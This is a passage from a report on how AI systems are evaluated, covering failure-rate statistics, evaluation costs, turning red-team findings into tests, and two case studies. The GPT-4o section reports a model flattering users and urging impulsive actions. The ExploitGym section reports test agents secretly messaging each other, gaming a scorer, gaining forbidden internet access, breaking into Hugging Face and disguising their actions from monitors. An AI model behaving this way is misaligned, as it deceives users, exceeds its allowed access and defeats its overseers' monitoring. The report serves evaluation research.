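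Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for the types of failure found by red teaming, and published work omits some of the information needed to make one. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) examines three lists of language-model errors, one with 15 to 20 categories drawn from about 300,000 failures. All three give the final number of categories without showing how it grew as researchers examined more failures. The paper proposes drawing repeated random subsets of the failures and plotting the number of categories against the size of the subset. If the curve is still rising at the end, the list is incomplete. If it is flat, more sampling of the same kind would probably add little, although very broad categories would also produce a flat curve.

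### Forecasting failures too rare to test

The zero-failure limit is based only on whether each response was safe or harmful. Evaluators can learn more from the same number of prompts if they can measure how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful response. A prompt with a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a dangerous recipe is more worrying than one with a 1 in a billion chance, even if both produce a refusal when tested.

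In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures that a test was too small to show. They first estimate each prompt's probability of producing the harmful behaviour. Often they do this by calculating the probability of one particular harmful sentence from the model's word probabilities, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of responses. They then plot the ten highest values on a scale where, according to extreme value theory, the largest should follow a straight line as the number of prompts grows. They extend this line to make a forecast for a larger set of prompts.

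Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have at least a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance of producing harm, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) chance. Narrowing the group tenfold reduced the size of the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. On Jones and colleagues' assumption, each further tenfold narrowing reduces the exponent by a quarter of its current size. The riskiest 1 in 10,000 prompts would then have a chance of at least 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 0.6 per cent, and the riskiest 1 in 100,000 a chance of at least about 2 per cent.

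Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 per cent of the forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the riskiest ten.

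An error of up to a factor of ten is tolerable for deciding whether to investigate a danger, but too large for judging a model against a pass mark. The method also assumes that real prompts resemble the test prompts and that users don't adapt their attacks to the model's replies. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for sets of prompts at most 1,000 times as large as the test set. They expect the method to work for billions of prompts, but nobody has shown that the trend stays linear that far.

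Angell and colleagues estimate the risk for one prompt at a time. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful responses more often, then correct for the alteration. If the unsafe version is 5,000 times as likely as the original to produce a given harmful response, that response counts as one five-thousandth of a failure. If 250 of 500 responses from the unsafe version are harmful and all have this weight, the original model's estimated harm rate is 1 in 10,000. Evaluators sampling from the original model would need nearly 30,000 responses for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one failure at that rate.

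In July, Kaur accepted that the limit on rare harms would move if somebody found a method that required less additional work than ordinary sampling as harms became rarer. Angell and colleagues' result, from April 2026, is a partial example. Their method doesn't contradict Kaur's theorem, which concerns independent trials of the model itself, but it weakens the practical conclusion for developers. Outsiders with only a chat window can't use it, because they can't alter the model or read its word probabilities.

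The method could still miss harms that the unsafe version seldom produces. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless changes of wording could alter a prompt's risk by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore poorly predict how the model responds to users who ask for the same thing in different words.

### From test inputs to real use

Even a precise failure rate applies only to a particular mix of inputs. Kaur points out that without an assumption about how test inputs relate to real ones, a test that finds no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. Test inputs can differ greatly from real ones. Kaur compared prompts from two well-known benchmarks with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users. On a measure of similarity, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 with one another but less than 0.06 with the real questions. This comparison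 is weak evidence about malicious users, whose requests may be much closer to the benchmarks.

If evaluators know how common different inputs are, they can adjust for the mixture. Suppose the health assistant fails on 1 per cent of clear questions and 20 per cent of vague ones. A test with equal numbers of both gives an average of 10.5 per cent. If 90 per cent of real questions are clear, the rate in use is:

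0.9 × 1 per cent + 0.1 × 20 per cent = 2.9 per cent

This works only for tested inputs. If another 5 per cent of conversations are in an untested language, those conversations alone could add as much as 5 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues' exposure formula makes the same kind of adjustment for harmful requests. Their appendix shows how two results in the main text, both for Claude 3 Haiku, went wrong.

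| | Violence and extremism | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real queries | 0.79% | 5.93% |
| Refusal rate in the main text | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Exposure that follows from that rate | 0.0015 | 0.0090 |
| Exposure printed in the main text | 0.0115 | 0.0012 |
| Refusal rate in the appendix | 84.8% | 80.6% |
| Exposure printed in the appendix | 0.0012 | 0.0115 |

The appendix figures agree with the formula, so Yu and colleagues seem to have swapped the two categories' refusal rates and results in the main table. By the corrected figures, a user's query is about ten times as likely to be an unrefused request for sexual content as one for violent or extremist content. Exposure to violence and extremism is about 17 times exposure to hate, not more than 160 times as the main text states. The mistake doesn't affect their general point that categories with similar refusal rates can have very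 different amounts of exposure.

The real queries came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with one public chatbot service, and Yu and colleagues warn that the service's users may not be typical. A company would do better to use its own records. It would also have to update them, because people may change what they ask once they learn what a model will answer.

Estimating harm from exposure takes further steps, which Yu and colleagues illustrate with copyright. They take a hypothetical platform that receives about 3.65 million queries a year and multiply that number by the share of queries that use known jailbreaks, the model's failure rate, the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit, and a typical award of about $31,600. This gives an expected cost of roughly $10,000 a year. Several of the inputs are guesses. For example, nobody knows what share of jailbreaks concern copyright,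 so the researchers assume that all of them do.

They also use a typical award where the formula requires an average. Awards ranged from a few hundred dollars to several million, and a few huge ones raise the average far above the typical figure. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the average is about 13 times the typical award, and the expected cost rises to more than $100,000 a year. A company that plans for the typical award could therefore badly underestimate its losses from such harms, even if it weights its failure rates by how common each request is.

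## What each kind of evaluation costs

Evaluators who want a tighter limit on a failure rate have to pay for more trials, so what they can prove depends partly on their budget. They pay some costs once, such as designing the evaluation, writing its items and having experts check them. Other costs recur with every system they test, including computing and the time of people who probe the system or read its replies. If F is the one-time cost, v the cost per system and n the number of systems:

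total cost = F + v × n

Suppose a benchmark for health assistants costs $200,000 to build and $2,000 to run, while an expert exploration costs $5,000 to set up and $60,000 for each assistant. (All four figures are invented.)

| Systems tested | Benchmark | Expert exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $202,000 | $65,000 |
| 3 | $206,000 | $185,000 |
| 4 | $208,000 | $245,000 |
| 10 | $220,000 | $605,000 |

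The benchmark is cheaper overall if at least four systems are tested. A developer that tests every monthly update would reach that number in four months, but a hospital choosing between two assistants would not. Price isn't the only consideration, because the two evaluations provide different information. The benchmark measures how often each assistant recognises emergencies that physicians have already described, while the experts might discover that an assistant mistakes the writer for the patient.

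### Paying for people's time

Much of the cost of a broad search by experts or the public is people's time. Taylor and colleagues' team had 40 person-hours to look for sandbagging in five models. Public exercises can be much larger. The online contest that Kennedy and colleagues describe ran during September and October 2024 and was open to any adult living in the United States. The CAMLIS event lasted three days. If 30 testers worked eight hours a day there, they spent 720 hours on software from four owners. Kennedy and colleagues don't give a budget or the number of hours worked for either event, or indicate whether participants were paid.

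Weidinger and colleagues reported that testing and scoring one chatbot in their structured exercise took 3,236 hours. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, that labor would cost about $81,000.

The laboratory trial of novices was larger still. If all 153 participants had attended all 39 four-hour sessions, they would have spent 23,868 hours in the laboratory. At the same assumed wage, their time would cost about $597,000, before staff, equipment and materials. Researchers could reuse the tasks for each newer model, but most of the cost would recur because they would need new participants who had not already practised.

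Human baselines, which show how well people do on the same tasks, are closer to a one-time cost. METR's RE-Bench has seven AI research tasks, each with an eight-hour limit. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), experts made 71 attempts for the baseline, or up to 568 hours of skilled work. The article puts the processor time for one pass by an AI system at $140 to $840.

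Shorter human baselines cost less. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, held a 4.5-hour contest to measure human performance on FrontierMath, its benchmark of advanced mathematics. The announcement, *FrontierMath competition*, guaranteed each participant $150 and offered a $10,000 prize pool. With a hypothetical 40 participants, the payments would total $16,000.

### Benchmark bills

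Some specific tests cost almost nothing. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a way to check whether a service that resells access to AI models is providing the model it advertises. Evaluators first collect 5,000 replies from the real model, which costs between 6 and 96 cents. Each later check takes 250 requests and costs less than 5 cents.

A much larger set of short questions can also be cheap. To estimate computing costs, *Every Eval Ever* (2026) assumes 100 tokens per question and 20 per answer, and adds 60 per cent for scoring by an AI judge. On these assumptions, and at the prices Hugging Face lists, 12,000 questions, the size of AILuminate's official set, would cost about 35 cents with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $58 with Claude Opus 4.1. With answers of 200 tokens, the cost for Claude Opus 4.1 would rise to about $317.

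Evaluations cost more when the system has to work through a long task. The table combines prices from Hugging Face, Epoch AI and *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025), which priced the same tests on three models. Ranges show how much the cost varies with the model and the software around it.

| Benchmark | One run | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Written science questions | $0.57–$81 |
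| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software repairs | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | Research and reasoning tasks with tools | $7.80–$2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 unsolved mathematics problems | About $20,000 |

A more expensive run does not always score higher. On a test of web tasks, one agent reached 40 per cent accuracy for $1,577, while another reached 42 per cent for $171. *EarlyEval* (2026) adds that published prices usually cover one run of one configuration, but developers may need dozens of runs while building an agent.

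The largest cost in the table comes from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The mathematician Thomas Bloom selected its 68 problems, all of which were unsolved in August 2026. A model gets one attempt at each and must stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours. The attempts therefore cost at most $20,400 per model, but the announcement does not give the cost of choosing and preparing the problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, for $218 and $247. Almost all of the model's spending went to the other 66 attempts, which ran out of budget.

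Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Astra solved five problems, but the total cost exceeded $220,000, and some solutions cost more than $300 each. Astra's official score of 3 per cent therefore describes what it can do in one attempt under the cap. A cap can make almost any test affordable, but a test capped at $300 may miss a dangerous ability that would appear with a budget of $1,000.

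*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated how the price of running benchmarks changes over time. It multiplied the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks by the lowest available prices between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. But the price of running the best model of the day rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the leading models were larger and did more reasoning before answering, which more than offset the savings from cheaper computing.

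The range of 3 to 18 is rough because the study's tables include only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. In the invented comparison, one year of growth at the top of the range would raise the cost of the $2,000 run to $36,000, and the benchmark would become cheaper than expert exploration at the ninth system instead of the fourth. By contrast, costs could fall for a regulator checking whether inexpensive models have reached last year's level.

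### When a narrow question is expensive

The cost of a narrow test depends on how many trials it needs and how long each one is. A few hundred short questions are usually cheap to run, but testing for a rare harm can require thousands of long trials.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at agent tasks, or $1.84 per attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that a run of SWE-bench Verified on the same leaderboard cost a median of $163, and that the most expensive model cost $32 per task. Hugging Face's list shows that these runs used the 50-task version. The next table applies such prices to the number of failure-free trials needed to put a 95 per cent upper limit on a failure rate.

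| Price of one trial | Limit of 1 in 100 (300 trials) | Limit of 1 in 1,000 (3,000 trials) | Limit of 1 in 10,000 (30,000 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01, assumed for a short reply | $3 | $30 | $300 |
| $1.84, the leaderboard's average | $550 | $5,500 | $55,000 |
| $32, its most expensive software repairs | $9,600 | $96,000 | $960,000 |

The leaderboard measures ability, but testing a coding agent for rare sabotage might require tasks about as long as the leaderboard's. At the highest price, testing whether the agent sabotages one task in 10,000 would cost 16 times as much as paying experts $60,000 to look for anything it might do wrong.

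Evaluators also have to repeat tasks to measure how consistent an agent is. Hugging Face cites a test on which performance fell from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when the agent had to succeed consistently over eight runs. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

According to Hugging Face, researchers could shorten one large set of written tests enough to cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best reduction was a factor of 2 to 3.5. Shorter benchmarks help people compare general ability, but tests for rare harms can't be shortened in the same way. One method reduced an exam of 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2 per cent, whereas a safety test with no failures in 100 replies shows only that the failure rate is probably below 3 per cent.

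A bill of $40,000 hardly matters to a company that spends $50 million or more on training a model, but it may exclude a university group or a journalist. Hugging Face recommends publishing full records of expensive runs so that other researchers don't have to pay for the same work again. However, outsiders who rely on a developer's records can't independently confirm that the developer ran the test properly.

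### Costs that budgets leave out

Evaluators may have to spend more money on a finished benchmark to correct its errors. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. The website systems-analysis.ru reports that Epoch AI later corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that checking 500 tasks for faults with an AI auditor costs $200 to $400, but experts may still have to decide which reported faults are real and how to fix them.

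Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), shows that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems by 29 October 2026, about two months after Bloom selected them. Future models may learn these solutions in training. Epoch AI can drop the solved problems and compare models on the rest, but a smaller set gives a less precise score. In the invented comparison, a benchmark that had to be rebuilt after every three systems would never become cheaper than expert exploration.

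*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that replacing benchmarks will become more expensive, because fewer people can write questions that the best models cannot answer, and training more experts takes years. This argument is theoretical, and the rising cost of writing difficult questions is an assumption, not a measured trend. Open-ended tools need maintenance too. Within four months of releasing Petri, Anthropic added 70 scenarios and made the conversations more realistic, so that models would be less likely to recognise a test.

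Evaluation can distress the people who do it. The testers and scorers in Weidinger and colleagues' study spent many hours on conversations that were sometimes meant to produce hate speech. An organisation that budgets only for wages may have nothing left for counselling, shorter shifts or replacing people who leave. AI judges can reduce how much disturbing material people read, but someone still has to label a sample to check the judge.

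Using volunteers can make an exercise look cheaper than it is. If 457 unpaid contestants each spent five hours, they would contribute 2,285 hours, worth about $57,000 at $25 an hour. Bogen warns that consultation can become tokenism when an organisation lacks the capacity or willingness to use what people tell it. Participants then give up their time without changing anything. Even a useful open-ended search may divert money from fixing harms the organisation already knows about.

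Delaying a release can cost more than the evaluation itself. If a product would earn $500,000 a month, waiting two months for a trial would cost $1 million in lost or postponed sales. Releasing it without waiting avoids that loss but exposes users to any harm the trial would have found.

Giving evaluators access also takes developers' staff time, which might not appear in an evaluator's budget. Engineers may need to prepare training data, build a secure connection or supply a version of the model without safety filters, as they did for the laboratory trial.

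### How automation changes the comparison

AI agents have made some broad searches much cheaper. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), the average audit by an agent with access to a model and its training data took several minutes and cost about $1. Longer audits cost disproportionately more because the agent processes the whole conversation again at every turn. Going from 15 turns to 30 nearly quadruples the text it processes if all turns are the same length, although providers charge less for text they have stored from earlier turns. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, a guide to using Petri, recommends limiting the number of turns to control costs.

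*SimpleAudit* estimates that Petri's open-ended searches use about 1.7 times as many tokens as Simula's tool of the same name, which compares systems. The estimate may be biased against Petri, a competing tool, but even a 1.7-fold difference is far smaller than the thirtyfold gap between $2,000 and $60,000 in the invented example.

People's time then becomes the main expense. Anthropic's trial of Petri produced 555 conversations for each model. At ten minutes per conversation, one person would need more than 92 hours to read them all. An AI judge can select the worst conversations, but somebody has to check that the whole procedure catches real faults. In the study with the $1 audits, training each altered model cost an average of $120. At that price, the 29 altered models needed as positive controls to support a claim of 90 per cent detection would cost $3,480.

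Suppose that automated exploration costs $20,000 to set up, including these controls, and $4,500 per system ($500 for 500 agent runs and $4,000 for an expert's reading). The $200,000 benchmark would then be cheaper only if at least 73 systems were tested. AI might also make the benchmark cheaper to build. For FrontierMath Erdős, AI translated 18 of the problem statements into Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, and Bloom reviewed the translations.

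*Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes having experts write difficult scenarios and scoring rules once, then using AI to apply them to many agents, so the experts don't have to repeat the work. This narrows the search, because scenarios written in advance mostly reveal the kinds of failure the experts had in mind. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, whose software the paper tests, so independent results would be stronger evidence that the method works.

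Automation saves less time and money in studies of what people do with a system. An agent can imitate a novice in conversation, but researchers who want to know whether a novice can grow cells in a laboratory still have to recruit novices and wait for the cells to grow.

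## How findings pass from one scope to the next

A broad search takes a lot of work to repeat, so an organisation that has found a serious fault usually wants a narrower test that it can run on every new version. Bousetouane notes that red teaming is often episodic unless somebody turns its discoveries into reusable tests. The conversion takes several steps, and evaluators lose some information at each. Findings can also lead evaluators from narrow tests back to a broad search, when an odd score or an accident shows that the tests have missed something.

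### From a conversation to a standard test

The table follows the interpreter's discovery that the health assistant mistakes the writer for the patient.

| Step | What evaluators do | What they gain | What they lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce it | Repeat her request in 40 new conversations | Other people can check the fault | Earlier messages that helped to cause it, if nobody kept them |
| Name the harm | Call it "mistakes the writer for the patient" | They can count related reports together | Details outside the name, such as the language she used |
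| Place it in a taxonomy | List it under medical errors | Later reviewers will look for it | Its links with faults under other headings |
| Study causes and consequences | Find out when it happens and whether pharmacists catch the wrong doses | They learn which cases matter most | Time, and attention to causes they did not suspect |
| Write items | Write 300 pairs of messages, one from a patient and one from a relative | They can compare versions and products | Long conversations and unusual variants |
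| Validate the scoring | Have two nurses score the same replies separately | Scores depend less on who gives them | Replies too ambiguous to score |
| Set a threshold | Agree on a maximum failure rate, then test with unused items | A clear basis for a decision | The difference between a narrow pass and a comfortable one |

The name a team gives a fault affects which cases it counts. If the team had called the fault "wrong doses for elderly patients", nobody would have counted the man whom the assistant congratulated on his pregnancy. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compare four widely used red-teaming datasets and find that each decides what is harmful on a different basis: people's preferences between replies, violations of a model's safety constraints, the success of a jailbreak, or a standard taxonomy. The same reply could count as harmful in one dataset and acceptable in another.

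Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish a conceptual gap, where the definition fails to capture the original concern, from measurement error, where the result differs from the true value of the quantity defined. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. More items and better scorers can reduce measurement error, but they would not make a test of elderly patients' doses cover the case of the pregnant husband. Chouldechova and colleagues complain that many jailbreak studies go straight from a vague concept such as "safety" to a set of prompts, so nobody can tell which of the two problems a study has.

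Findings usually lose the most context when evaluators write the test items. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that practitioners' ideas of risk lead them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and who the user is. The interpreter's discovery depends on all three. Suppose the assistant confuses the two people in 2 per cent of first replies, but in 20 per cent of replies by the fifth message, when it has lost track of who is ill. A test of single messages would give an error rate of 2 per cent. Evaluators can reduce this problem by including some long conversations and keeping the original transcript with a note of what the items leave out.

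Checking the scoring requires more than counting how often two people agree. Suppose each nurse marks 10 per cent of the replies as failures, and they agree on 90 per cent of all replies. If they had marked replies at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 82 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

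The nurses' agreement is therefore less than halfway from chance to perfect. They probably disagree about what counts as mistaking the writer for the patient, and the team should clarify the definition before it sets a threshold.

### Why the first observations cannot confirm the pattern

Conversations that suggest a pattern can't also confirm it. Suppose testers hold 50 conversations with each of 20 groups of users, and the assistant's true failure rate is 10 per cent for every group. Each group should produce about five failures, but some will produce more by chance. The group with the most will have about nine on average, which is a failure rate of 18.5 per cent, nearly twice the true rate.

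There is also a 39 per cent chance that at least one group will have ten or more failures. A result this bad would have a p-value of about 0.025 and would look like good evidence of a problem if the testers had chosen that group beforehand, but they chose it because of its result. If a different group had looked worst by chance, they would have formed a different hypothesis and found equally good support for it. If they hold 50 new conversations with the group that looked worst, they should expect five failures, the same as for any other group.

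Testers who already have plenty of conversations can set a random half aside before anyone reads them, explore the other half, and test what they find on the reserved half. Testing on only half the data makes the confidence interval about 1.4 times as wide. New conversations take more work to collect, but they can come from different testers, which makes it possible to check whether the fault depends on one person's way of asking.

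Repairing a system can lead to the same mistake. If engineers use the 300 pairs of messages to fix the assistant, a perfect score on them may only mean that the assistant now handles those particular pairs. The team needs new pairs, preferably written by people who haven't seen the originals.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed a review that included both broad and narrow evaluations.

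Before a release, experienced OpenAI staff talked to each new model to judge its behaviour, in what they informally called "vibe checks". The company also ran tests on fixed datasets, safety evaluations, and an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared it with the old one. The fixed tests generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the update, but some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

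OpenAI had already listed sycophancy as a harm, but its release process had no test for it. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, the company's published specification for its models discouraged such behaviour, and researchers there were studying related issues such as emotional reliance.

OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' impressions. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use had shown that something was wrong, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of bad behaviour could affect many of them.

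The A/B test was probably weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training signals, and it believes that this favoured more agreeable replies. Its A/B tests used the same kind of rating to judge models. A model that had learned to win approval could therefore do well on the test because it was harmfully agreeable, even though the ratings came from new users.

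OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days to find out what its testers had noticed. It describes only two options, launching the update or withholding it because of subjective warnings. During the delay, it could have shown the model the same bad business plan twice, once as the user's own idea and once as a stranger's, and compared the praise. A large difference would have turned the testers' vague impression into a specific, measured problem. Even this test would have missed some of the harm, since a model can fuel someone's anger without praising anything.

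It is easy to give the testers too much credit in hindsight. They may have felt that many earlier models were slightly off, in which case the warning carried little information. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had that impression. Companies could find out how informative such impressions are by recording them before every release and checking them against later problems.

The company has since said that it will add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also plans to let some volunteers try certain models before release. These changes give broad findings more influence on launch decisions, though the commitment sets no threshold for how strong an impression must be to stop a launch.

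### A cyber test that led to a break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cyber abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent tries to exploit a known weakness in software and proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of data. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what its models can do and which safeguards they need before release, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

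OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 went on to join the attack.

Faulty tasks seem to have contributed to the cheating. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received a task that was impossible by mistake. An impossible task in an ordinary benchmark merely lowers every model's score, but here it gave persistent agents a reason to look for a way around the test.

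Agents quickly worked out how to produce the hidden data without solving their tasks. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI places more emphasis on their search for solutions online, though it agrees that reasoning about the scorer led many of them to continue. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

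Those scores could not have shown what happened, because they did not measure harm to an outside company. An agent that cheated and then submitted the data could pass, while one that refused to join the attack and left its task unsolved would fail. ExploitGym tested a specific ability, but the most important result of running it was how the agents behaved when they could not succeed honestly.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier signs and failed to act on them. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and gaining forbidden internet access. In early July, heavy agent activity caused an internal service to fail, and security staff repaired it. The leaders handling the failure did not know about the message board or understand what the communication meant, and testing resumed.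 The May observation should have reopened the broad question of what the agents were doing, but it did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests. OpenAI was also not running its tools for monitoring agents' written reasoning on these evaluations.

After the break-in, the investigation became exploratory again. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, sorted the messages into categories, and counted how the agents' activities changed over time. They had to rely heavily on AI agents for this work, and those agents were often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised its actions, so even the raw record was not fully trustworthy. The inquiry did not cover the earlier incidents in training or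 OpenAI's own response, and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

OpenAI has turned part of the incident into a specific test, which measures how readily a model compromises infrastructure while taking ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. That is a large improvement, but how much it matters depends on the starting rate and the number of agents. If 1 per cent of agents compromised infrastructure without these protections and 0.01 per cent did so with them, a run of 30,000 protected agents would still include about three that did, and even one might be enough if it shared its discovery with the others.

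OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. But during its investigation, it had used hindsight to make its monitor better at detecting the kinds of behaviour involved. If the current system includes those improvements, OpenAI has used the same incident to develop the monitor and to judge it. The claim is reasonable evidence that the monitor would catch a repeat of this incident, but much weaker evidence that it would catch a different one. A fairer test would use staged break-ins by people who had not seen how the monitor works, and harmless runs to count false alarms.

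### ARIA: three kinds of testing for the same task

NIST designed its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) to examine the same tasks at three levels, which the *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out. In model testing, evaluators use fixed prompts to confirm an application's claimed abilities. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it as they normally might.

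*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The applications' tasks were to plan meals, plan trips, or give information about television series without revealing spoilers. Failures at these harmless tasks stood in for more serious risks. For instance, an application that reveals the end of a series represents one that leaks private or dangerous information. This makes testing safe, but somebody still has to show that how well a model withholds spoilers predicts how well it protects medical records.

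The design leaves some room for discovery. Field testers began with a session on any topic they liked, and a questionnaire asked red teamers whether they had produced harms outside the assigned scenario. Evaluators could follow up on the red teamers' answers in a later search.

NIST combined experts' annotations and testers' answers in what it calls a measurement tree, where each branch summarises the scores below it. *Branching Out* (2025) presents this as a way to combine user feedback, expert judgement and benchmark results. The next table gives the example results from the NIST (2025) pilot report. Higher scores mean greater risk, up to 10. The rows cover different applications and tasks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

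| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B: television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C: meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

With fixed prompts alone, the trip planner would have looked almost free of problems, and the meal planner would have looked much worse than it did to either group of people. Neither result is necessarily wrong. The meal prompts included awkward requests that ordinary users may seldom make, such as one for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". A large difference between levels is a good reason to read the conversations.

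The overall figure is the highest of the three scores in each row, so some of this information is lost. Application B's 4.29 came from field testing, where users gave it middling ratings for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, but its risk score for revealing spoilers was zero. A reader who saw only the 4.29 might assume that the application revealed spoilers, when users' main complaint seems to have been that it wasn't very useful.

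The method of combining answers also affects the result. The published figures imply that the users' five answers for application B were summarised by their median, 5.00, rather than their average, 3.33. Using the average would lower the field-testing score to 3.46, and red teaming would then determine the overall score, 3.55.

NIST decided which questions measured which concept only after testing. This is reasonable in a pilot, but it lets evaluators choose a combination of questions that makes the results look flattering or alarming, and NIST intends to decide this during design in future. A question-and-answer article from AFCEA, a defence and technology association, explains that ARIA is a research programme and not a system of oversight or certification. NIST added a planning manual for evaluations of this kind in September 2026.

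Some of the programme's findings never reached outside evaluators. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a red-teaming exercise in October 2024 in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems. This seems to be the CAMLIS event that Kennedy and colleagues describe without giving results. If nobody outside can read the findings, other organisations can't reproduce them or write tests for them, and may have to rediscover them.

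### When a harm is ready for a standard test

Standardising too early can make a poor definition hard to change. Bogen recommends exploratory assessment for this problem, among others. Once companies have paid for a test and published their scores, they have reasons to keep it even if it measures the wrong thing. But the GPT-4o case shows that waiting to standardise also causes problems.

A good first sign that a fault can be tested against a standard is that people who did not discover it can recognise it. In the ARIA pilot, annotators had to judge whether an application had broken its rules by revealing prohibited information or withholding permitted information. NIST labels 741 of the answers to this question non-calibrated, and 111 of those (15 per cent) were "unable to determine". A smaller calibrated set contains only yes and no answers. If annotators cannot agree on real conversations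 even after training, a pass mark would make the results look more precise than they are.

Some faults are much easier to judge than others. Bousetouane separates failures that evaluators can verify from a record of an agent's actions from those they must score subjectively. Evaluators can check a log to see whether an agent contacted a forbidden server, provided that the agent cannot alter the log. Scorers need more examples and a more careful definition to judge whether a reply is too flattering, because that depends on the user and the situation.

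Evaluators should also know roughly how the fault varies. If each new tester still finds a different form of it, a fixed set of items will be out of date almost at once. Evaluators can be more confident in the test when new searches mostly find familiar forms and the test gives the right result for positive and negative controls.

As with any specific test, the score should also predict harm in real use, and the threshold needs a reason, such as how many wrong doses pharmacists can reliably catch.

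A harm that lacks some of these signs can still influence a decision. In early 2025, sycophancy was probably not ready for an industry-wide pass mark, because nobody had settled how much agreement is too much or how to score it in long conversations. But developers could have used a rough internal test and a rule that somebody must investigate when experienced testers feel uneasy. Developers can already run a simple check for whether an agent has broken out of its test environment and reached a forbidden system. A standard measure of how agents will behave among thousands of other agents is much further off, since the only large example so far surprised the people running the test.

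## Which scopes laws and company frameworks require

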